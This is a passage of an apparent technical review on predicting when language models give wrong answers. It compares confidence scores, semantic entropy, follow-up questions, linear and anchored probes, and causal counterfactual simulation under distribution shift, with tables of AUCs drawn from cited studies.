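Most wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, which a deception probe is not designed to detect. Correctness prediction is the task of judging whether a model's answer to a question is right. An operator could use it to send doubtful answers to a person. Correctness labels are easier to get than deception labels because researchers can check each answer against a reference without knowing what the model believes.

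### Confidence, agreement and probes

The simplest behavioral predictors use the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer. One version uses the lowest of these probabilities, because one wrong name or date can make the whole answer wrong. Researchers can also measure stated confidence by showing the model its answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and recording the probability of "yes".

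Another method samples perhaps ten answers to the same question and checks how often they agree. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Connecticut and answers Hartford eight times and New Haven twice. The entropy of its answers is about 0.50 nats. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and 0 if they all agreed. A model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times therefore looks perfectly reliable by this measure, but internal predictors might catch such errors.

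The internal predictors are mostly linear probes trained on answers that researchers marked right or wrong. A probe on the last token of the question can only estimate whether the model tends to get that question right, because the model has not answered yet. A probe on the answer can also tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe predicts errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In a long sentence about Connecticut's capital, for example, only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They used a language model to find these exact answer tokens and trained probes on the activations there. The table gives AUCs for two of their four models on new questions from the same dataset.

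| Predictor | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest output score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Stated confidence in the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

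The exact-answer probe had the highest AUC in every comparison, though it beat the last-token probe by only 0.02 on Llama's trivia answers. Its lead over the output-based scores was largest on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes, where its AUC was at least 0.92 on both models and no output-based score exceeded 0.63. The comparison omits agreement among repeated answers, and it omits outside judges because the researchers used only signals from the model's own computation.

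Another experiment in the same paper suggests that probes are best at spotting the uncertainty that repeated sampling also reveals, and much weaker on the errors that sampling misses. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained new probes to predict the pattern of answers. These probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, their AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.67.

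However, when Orgad and colleagues used the correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. A majority vote fails on those questions, so the activations held information that a count of answers lacks. The probe was trained on the same kind of question, though, and its advantage might not carry over to other kinds.

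### Error probes on a new dataset

Earlier work on that point was mixed. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, argued in 2023 that there was still no lie detector for language models. Orgad and colleagues describe the probes in these earlier studies as performing worse on new datasets but staying well above chance.

They then ran a broader test, training probes on each of ten datasets and testing them on the others. On an unfamiliar dataset, a trained probe rarely beat their strongest output-based score, the lowest token score in the exact answer, which needs no training data. Most of the probes' AUCs were above 0.5, but most of that advantage disappeared when they subtracted the output-based score's AUC, which weakens the evidence that models represent truthfulness in one general way.

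Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness.

Two choices in the design favored the probes, which makes the negative result more convincing. The researchers chose each probe's layer and token by performance on the test dataset, which an operator could not do. They also counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUC of 0.3 became 0.7. An operator who didn't know the ranking was reversed would tend to trust wrong answers more than right ones.

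### One direction for truth, or many

Other researchers have studied truth probes, which judge whether a statement is true, and looked for a direction in the activations that works on every task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally failed on new tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only between probes that pointed in similar directions. "Orthogonal" is a little strong, since a cosine similarity below 0.5 includes any angle above 60 degrees.

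The training data may be much of the problem. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warned that probes trained on one or a few datasets may overfit to spurious features. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.61 to 0.96, so the signal was present, but the TruthfulQA probes had learned the wrong direction.

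Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the AUC for Mistral-7B by 42 points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions. It did almost nothing for the smallest GPT-2 model, whose average AUC went from 0.500 to 0.503.

Joint training still needs examples of the right kinds. On Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred to the other four but missed sycophantic lying and what it calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them. This result is good evidence for a shared direction, but an operator who meets a new type of falsehood has no examples of it to train on.

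Wording alone does not explain all transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that use only words and short phrases.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, wording only | Accuracy, Llama-2-13B probe | Accuracy, Llama-2-70B probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons of numbers | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
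| "Larger than" statements | "Smaller than" statements | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Random guessing would score 0.50. The first row is strong evidence that the probes detect more than wording. In the second row, the number pairs that make one kind of statement true make the other false, which probably explains why the wording classifier was always wrong. The smaller model's probe did almost as badly. Comparing a probe with a wording classifier doesn't show whether asking the model would work just as well.

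How well probes transfer also differs between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on three datasets and compared their accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. Llama's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 points on familiar datasets and 15.2 points on unfamiliar ones. For Gemma and Qwen, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average. Always guessing the same label is a much weaker baseline than the model's confidence, so even Llama's results don't show that probes predict wrong answers better than confidence does.

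### Fifty follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tried to predict correctness without any internal access. After the model answers, they ask it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" GPT-4 wrote most of them. For a question x, an answer a and a follow-up question q_j, they record

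z_j = probability that the model replies "yes" to q_j after x and a

They add the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer and, for tasks with fixed options, the probability of each option. A linear classifier then learns which patterns go with correct answers. The approach resembles the unrelated-questions lie detector, but it predicts whether an answer is correct. If a company's interface doesn't reveal probabilities, an operator can ask each question several times and use the share of "yes" replies instead, which lowered AUC by less than two points in their test.

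To test distribution shift, the researchers used Llama-3-70B and trained predictors on one of two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and Natural Questions, then tested them on the other.

| Predictor | AUC, SQuAD to Natural Questions | AUC, Natural Questions to SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | 0.57 | 0.53 |
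| Confidence before answering | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Confidence after answering | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Follow-up questions | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The probe was at chance in both directions, while the follow-up questions performed best. In the second column, however, asking 50 questions scored only 0.01 higher than asking a single question about confidence. A single confidence score leaves almost nothing to fit to the training dataset, so it is unlikely to pick up a spurious correlation there. The risk is higher for a classifier on about 50 numbers, and much higher for a probe on thousands.

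Sam and colleagues call it surprising that their method can outperform predictors with internal access. But their only activation baseline used the last token. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, moving a probe from the last token to the exact answer raised its AUC by 0.02 to 0.18, so a probe on the exact answer might have scored above chance in Sam and colleagues' tests.

Neither team's main comparison included the other's best method. Orgad and colleagues didn't test follow-up questions or repeated answers there, and Sam and colleagues didn't test an exact-answer probe. The two papers therefore don't show which method would predict wrong answers better on an unfamiliar dataset. For now, an operator who can't collect labels from the new setting has better evidence for asking the model than for training a probe.

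### Describing activations by their distance to known examples

Sam and colleagues also moved their predictor between Llama models of different sizes, but they couldn't do the same with the probe, because the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, solve this problem with anchors, which are fixed examples that serve as reference points. For mathematics, the method has three steps:

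1. Pick 300 training problems as anchors. Run the model on each one and join its activations from every layer into one long vector, g(a_i) for anchor i.
2. For a new input x, compute the angle between its vector and each anchor's:

   r_i(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) )

3. Train a linear probe on the 300 angles instead of the activations.

A small angle means the model's activations on the new input resemble its activations on that anchor. The list has 300 entries regardless of the model's size, and a given entry refers to the same example in every model.

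Bakker and Louizos trained the probes on 2,000 hard mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. After a model had written 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicted whether the finished solution would be right. They then applied the probes to the easier problems in GSM8K, without using any GSM8K labels. They also tested shifts between trivia datasets and between two collections of prompts for safety monitoring, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The table gives averages over the models tested.

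| Test | AUC, standard probe | AUC, anchored probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New MATH problems | 0.779 | 0.818 |
| MATH to GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 |
| Trivia, average of 12 shifts | 0.824 | 0.870 |
| BeaverTails to Toxic-chat | 0.727 | 0.702 |
| Toxic-chat to BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 |

Anchoring helped most on the shift to GSM8K. On the safety labels it made no difference on average, with a loss in one direction and a gain in the other. On trivia, about four fifths of the total gain came from the four shifts in which the probe had trained on TruthfulQA, and the other eight gained about 0.013 each. The trivia probes predicted which option was correct, regardless of which one the model chose, so only the mathematics results concern the model's own errors.

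Even the improved probe would be a modest filter. At a threshold that accepts 10% of the wrong GSM8K solutions, the standard probe accepted 18% of the right ones and the anchored probe accepted 37%. The models solved about 91% of the problems, so out of 1,000 solutions the anchored probe would accept about 333 right ones and 9 wrong ones. A person would have to check the remaining 658 to find the other 82 errors.

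The gain probably comes from using angles rather than from using every layer. Anchored probes on a single layer did nearly as well on new MATH problems, and standard probes on all layers did no better than single-layer ones on trivia. The angles may help because they give the probe only 300 inputs, but the experiments don't test that explanation separately. Because the anchors come from the training data, they may also describe unfamiliar inputs poorly. Toxic-chat's real conversations were farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails examples were from the Toxic-chat anchors, and mixing anchors from both collections did not reliably help.

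The GSM8K comparison includes only probes, so it can't show whether the model's own confidence would have matched 0.753. The follow-up questions had similar AUCs on GSM8K, 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. But those tests used different models, finished answers and a classifier trained on GSM8K itself, so they don't settle which method is better.

Anchored probes have a clearer advantage when the model changes. A probe trained on other models' MATH solutions had an AUC of 0.780 on a new model, the same as a standard probe trained on that model's own solutions. When both the model and the dataset changed, the AUC on GSM8K was 0.705. The mathematics probe failed to transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where its AUC was 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model. Trivia probes transferred well to the same model, so an operator can't infer from success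 on one task that a probe will work on another.

### A robot that is about to fail

The same question arises for models that control robots. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested it in a simulator on five tasks, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images, but in only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

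The researchers trained a linear probe to recognize the steps shortly before a failure, which could be a dropped object, the wrong object, stalled progress or running out of time. A simpler probe used the difference between the average activations of failed and successful attempts. For the behavioral baseline, action disagreement, they shifted the image slightly at random several times and measured how much the model's actions varied, which is similar to checking whether repeated answers agree.

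| Monitor | AUC, covered image | AUC, shifted camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Difference of averages | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | Not reported |

Action disagreement did no better than chance, perhaps because a policy can be consistently wrong, just as a language model can repeat a wrong answer. Mahato and Ren got the 0.972 by fitting and testing the probe on covered images with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar data. When they applied the probe without retraining to images from a shifted camera, most of its lead over the simpler probe disappeared. They reported no behavioral baseline for that shift, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would beat one there.

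The study also has no baseline that uses only the camera images, so the same information may have been available without the activations. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may be detecting poor image quality or how far the task has progressed. Task progress is a serious possibility because some failures are attempts that ran out of time, and a simple step counter might rank those steps well.

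The probe also gave too many warnings. With its threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on normal images, it still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on those images. Some may have been justified, since the robot often fails even with a clear view, but an operator who stopped the robot at every warning would do so about three times per attempt.

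## Does knowing the mechanism predict failures on new inputs?

The error probes that failed on new datasets read activations at places chosen by convention, such as the last token, or by accuracy on the training data. Huang and colleagues point out that many places in a network hold information that tracks correctness on familiar inputs, but the model uses only a few of them to compute its answer. Their correctness predictor reads only those few, which they find by experiment.

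### Finding a causal variable

One of the tasks asks the model to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. After "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a pen to", the right answer is Anna. Earlier interpretability research suggests that a model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. The position is a causal variable, an intermediate result that the answer depends on.

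To find where the model stores the position, researchers swap activations between two inputs, which they call an interchange intervention. They run the model on a source sentence and save its activations at one layer. Then they run it on a base sentence, replace part of the activations at the matching layer and word, and let the run continue. If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, the altered activations are

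h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along a few chosen directions. For example, if h_b is (3, 5), h_s is (−2, 9) and the only chosen direction is the first coordinate, h′ is (−2, 5).

Suppose the base is the sentence about Anna and Ben, and the unrepeated name in the source sentence came second. If the chosen directions encode that name's position, the model should complete the base sentence with "Ben" after the swap. Since Ben doesn't appear in the source sentence, this would show that the swap transferred a position, not a name.

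Huang and colleagues found the directions with distributed alignment search, a training method that adjusts them to maximize interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the expected answer. They trained on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model answers correctly. In this task, the best location was a set of 256 directions in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

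### Counterfactual simulation

Once researchers have located the variable, they can check whether the model is still using it on a new input. Suppose the new sentence is "Then, Carla and David were working at the station. Carla decided to give a book to", and the model answers "David". Counterfactual simulation has five steps:

1. Convert the answer into a value of the variable. David is the second name, so the value should be "second".
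2. Save the activations along the position directions at the second mention of Carla.
3. Insert them into a run on a verified input, one that the model is known to answer correctly, such as the sentence about Anna and Ben.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Ben", the second name, instead of "Anna".
5. Repeat with other verified inputs and average the results.

With k verified inputs, the score for a new input x is

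score(x) = (1/k) × Σ_i [1 if run i gives the expected answer after the swap, otherwise 0]

If the model had answered "Carla" while its activations still held "second", the expected answer in step 4 would have been "Anna", but the swap would have produced "Ben", lowering the score. The score would also drop if the activations for the new sentence didn't clearly encode a position.

Averaging over verified inputs matters because the answer also depends on the rest of the activations, which Huang and colleagues call the background. If V is the variable, B the background and Y the answer, the average estimates

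P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

which measures how reliably the variable determines the answer whatever the background. When answers are hard to parse, the researchers use the probability of the expected answer's first few tokens instead of a yes-or-no check.

The method can miss a systematic error. If the model computed the wrong position for Carla's sentence and answered accordingly, every swap would be consistent with its answer and the score would be high. An operator could catch the error by working out the correct position from the sentence, but could then answer the question without the model.

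Value probing avoids the additional runs. It trains a linear classifier on verified inputs to read the variable's value from the chosen directions. The score is the probability the classifier gives the most likely value on a new input, such as 0.98 for "second". Unlike an ordinary error probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when the model is usually right. But a linear classifier can be very confident about activations far from anything in its training data, which may limit value probing under shift.

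### Five tasks and ten shifts

The main experiments used the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had to complete sentences with names, judge whether a price lay between two bounds, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. In the last task, it was asked which book a passage came from, and an answer counted as wrong if it revealed the source.

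The researchers tested each task under two shifts that changed the prompt but not the task. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The baselines were several measures of the model's confidence and a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers at the last token of the prompt. The researchers also trained the same kind of probe at the location of the causal variable. The table gives the AUC for seven of the ten shifts, and each row uses the best of four confidence scores.

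| Shift | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities: template in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
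| MMLU: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 shifts, and Huang and colleagues report an average AUC gain of 13.84% over earlier baselines. In their table, its average lead over the better of confidence and the last-token probe is about 0.08. Roughly four fifths of that lead comes from two shifts, changing the currency sign and writing the names in Chinese, in the two tasks whose mechanisms researchers know best.

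Confidence was clearly the better predictor when the Harry Potter passages were longer. The lead on reworded questions was smaller than the variation between the three random splits of the data. On MMLU, counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than confidence on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810) and slightly better when the researchers added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A". MMLU questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format, so the known mechanism covers only how the model picks an option, not how it works out the answer.

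Comparing the two probe columns is the cleanest test of whether knowing the mechanism helps, because the probes use the same classifier and labels and differ only in location. On the six shifts to the names, prices and cities tasks, moving the probe from the last token to the causal variable raised its AUC by 0.02 to 0.22, an average of 0.11. On MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable is already at the last token, so knowing its location couldn't improve the probe.

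The baselines did not include repeated sampling, follow-up questions or a second model as a judge. The experiment therefore shows that causal locations beat conventional ones on several tasks, but not that counterfactual simulation beats the best black-box predictor.

### When the method is worth using

Huang and colleagues chose shifts that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. In the cities task, they also varied the size of the shift by showing the model two examples from a single country before asking about a city in another country.

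| Country of the examples | Model's accuracy (%) | AUC, confidence | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam | 89 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85 | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72 | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The model was 90% accurate on familiar prompts. When the shift barely affected its accuracy, confidence was as good a predictor as counterfactual simulation. As accuracy fell, confidence became much less informative, while counterfactual simulation stayed about the same. The main comparison uses the figures for Suriname, where the gap between the two methods is largest. A method that still works when the model gets much worse is valuable, but under milder shifts, an operator should expect a smaller gain than the headline average.

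For the names and prices tasks, anyone who can write the causal account the method requires can also write a short program that gives the right answer. The largest gains therefore came where an operator least needs a predictor. Huang and colleagues reply that a partial account can be enough, as with the multiple-choice format. They suggest using the method on template-based benchmarks and on medical records where the model refers to entries in a structured database.

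Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of computation. On the prices task, the first 98 tokens of an answer gave the best predictions. With 16 verified inputs, checking those tokens would take 1,568 model steps, compared with 98 to write them. The researchers did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama for this reason. Value probing takes about as much computation as an ordinary probe, but it did worse than counterfactual simulation on all seven shifts in the first table.

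### The same methods on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a task without a known mechanism. They had two open models write programs, then asked each model to say in one word whether its own program was correct. The causal variable was the model's internal yes-or-no verdict, which they located in six directions at the last prompt token. They then tried to predict whether the verdict was right.

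The two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, gave verdicts that were only 57% to 74% accurate when right and wrong programs counted equally, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust. Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in the other two. The table gives average AUCs.

| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
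| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Linear probe on all activations | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

On Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 on new languages, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.063. Repeating a run on another machine could change a single result by up to 0.02, so the lead is real but small. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

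To test whether a probe on six numbers transfers well simply because it has few weights to overfit, Campos and colleagues also trained value probes on six random directions. On Qwen, these had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions. The gain therefore came from the choice of directions. Counterfactual simulation, which requires additional runs, did no better than reading the learned directions directly.

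Neither method transferred reliably between types of programming problem. The researchers trained the predictors on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and tested them on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. On Qwen, every trained predictor fell below chance, to between 0.45 and 0.49, while confidence scored 0.55. In the opposite direction, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, close to confidence at 0.67. Moving a problem from Python to Java changes its surface, much like the shifts in the earlier study, but moving between these benchmarks also changes the skills needed. A causal variable found on one kind of problem may therefore not help with the other.

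Much of the gain on new languages came from recognizing problems on which the model's verdicts are often wrong. When the researchers compared right and wrong verdicts only within the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 on Qwen. An operator could use the predictor to choose which problems need proper testing, but it is little help in finding the wrong verdict among several programs for one problem.

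The causal methods also lost their advantage when the task was to predict whether the program itself passed its tests. On Qwen, they did about as well as the best non-causal method for each pair of languages, but on gpt-oss, value probing did significantly worse.

The gpt-oss results show that layers where swaps succeed can be poor places to look for predictors. At layers 17 to 21, swapping the verdict produced the expected answer 91% to 95% of the time, but value probes there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than random directions. At layers 11 and 13, swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68. An internal "yes" makes the model answer "yes" whether or not the program works, so finding it does not necessarily reveal an error.

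Huang and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. Locations with higher swap accuracy generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as swap accuracy approached 100%. They suggest that a model can compute some intermediate results easily even on inputs it goes on to get wrong. This limits how much causal tests can help predict failures, since a useful variable must be both necessary for the answer and likely to break when the model makes a mistake.

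The test on code resembles the MMLU task more than the names task, because nobody has a causal account of how either model judges a program. Its results don't contradict the strong results on names and prices, but the test is closer to what an operator faces when trying to predict failures on a realistic task.

### Whether an explanation survives a change of data

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a mechanism still operates on each new input. Many interpretability studies instead describe a mechanism on one dataset without establishing whether the description holds on other data.

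Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified versions of small transformers trained on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. They simplified each model by keeping only the main directions in which its activations vary, or by sorting the activations into clusters. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on tests of systematic generalization. In some cases the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed, and in others the simplified version did better. In the latter cases, a researcher relying on the simplified version would wrongly expect the original to succeed.

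*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a 2024 paper, gives a small example of how such errors can arise in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four directions. Sparse autoencoders can similarly lose information that a probe needs.

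Another common kind of explanation is a circuit, a small set of the model's components that researchers believe performs a task. The best-known circuit completes sentences with names in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this circuit on two variations of the prompts that, according to the published explanation, should have made it fail. The circuit kept working and did much better than the full model, whose performance fell. Most of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, behaved almost exactly as they did on ordinary prompts.

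So the explanation was wrong about how the circuit would behave, and the circuit did not match the full model well. Someone who used the circuit as a stand-in for GPT-2 would have overestimated how well the model handles the changed prompts. Counterfactual simulation is less prone to this error because it uses the full model's activations on the new input, but it still requires researchers to choose the right variable.

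Circuits may also differ in how well they survive a shift. In a test on image models reported in *Certified Circuits* (2026), researchers found circuits using ImageNet photographs, then searched for them again using shifted collections. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. A method that leaves out components whose place in the circuit is uncertain had a higher median overlap than the baselines, except on ImageNet-O, a collection of anomalous images, where the overlap varied widely for both. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports, from three case studies, that a circuit's stability can predict aspects of how well a model generalizes.

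### Patterns that predict behavior without causing it

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a counterexample in small networks.

They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal counts but is not properly nested, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

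All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings where the rules give different answers, most models either counted brackets or checked their nesting. A small third group judged each string by its first bracket. That shortcut would have failed on half of the negative training examples, so these models must have used it only on unfamiliar strings, and testing on familiar data would not have revealed it.

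Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads on familiar strings only. In some models, a head's attention separated the positions where the string had closed more brackets than it had opened from all other positions. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. No one-layer model had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

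To test whether these heads caused the behavior, the researchers replaced the models' attention patterns with uniform attention, which treats all earlier tokens equally. In models with heads that always attend to violations, this lowered nesting accuracy on unfamiliar strings, as expected. But in models with heads that attend to violations only when the string's final bracket is itself a violation, uniform attention raised nesting accuracy, so these heads had been suppressing the nesting rule even though their presence predicted that a model had it.

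The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. If that is true of larger models, a causal test on familiar inputs could miss a component that matters a great deal on new ones. This is a problem for mechanism-informed predictors, because researchers usually locate the variables these predictors use on familiar inputs.

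A second experiment used 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", but a model can get the training examples right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or, correctly, the main verb's auxiliary. Models with an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary usually applied the correct rule to new sentences. Removing the head's attention pattern left their behavior essentially unchanged.

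Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow, using a pattern they had checked across hundreds of models, while Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from a single model were wrong. Someone who runs one large chatbot doesn't have hundreds of comparable models with known rules to learn from. Li and colleagues also expect their approach to be harder to use on larger models, where single attention heads matter less, and on realistic tasks, where researchers seldom know the competing rules in advance.
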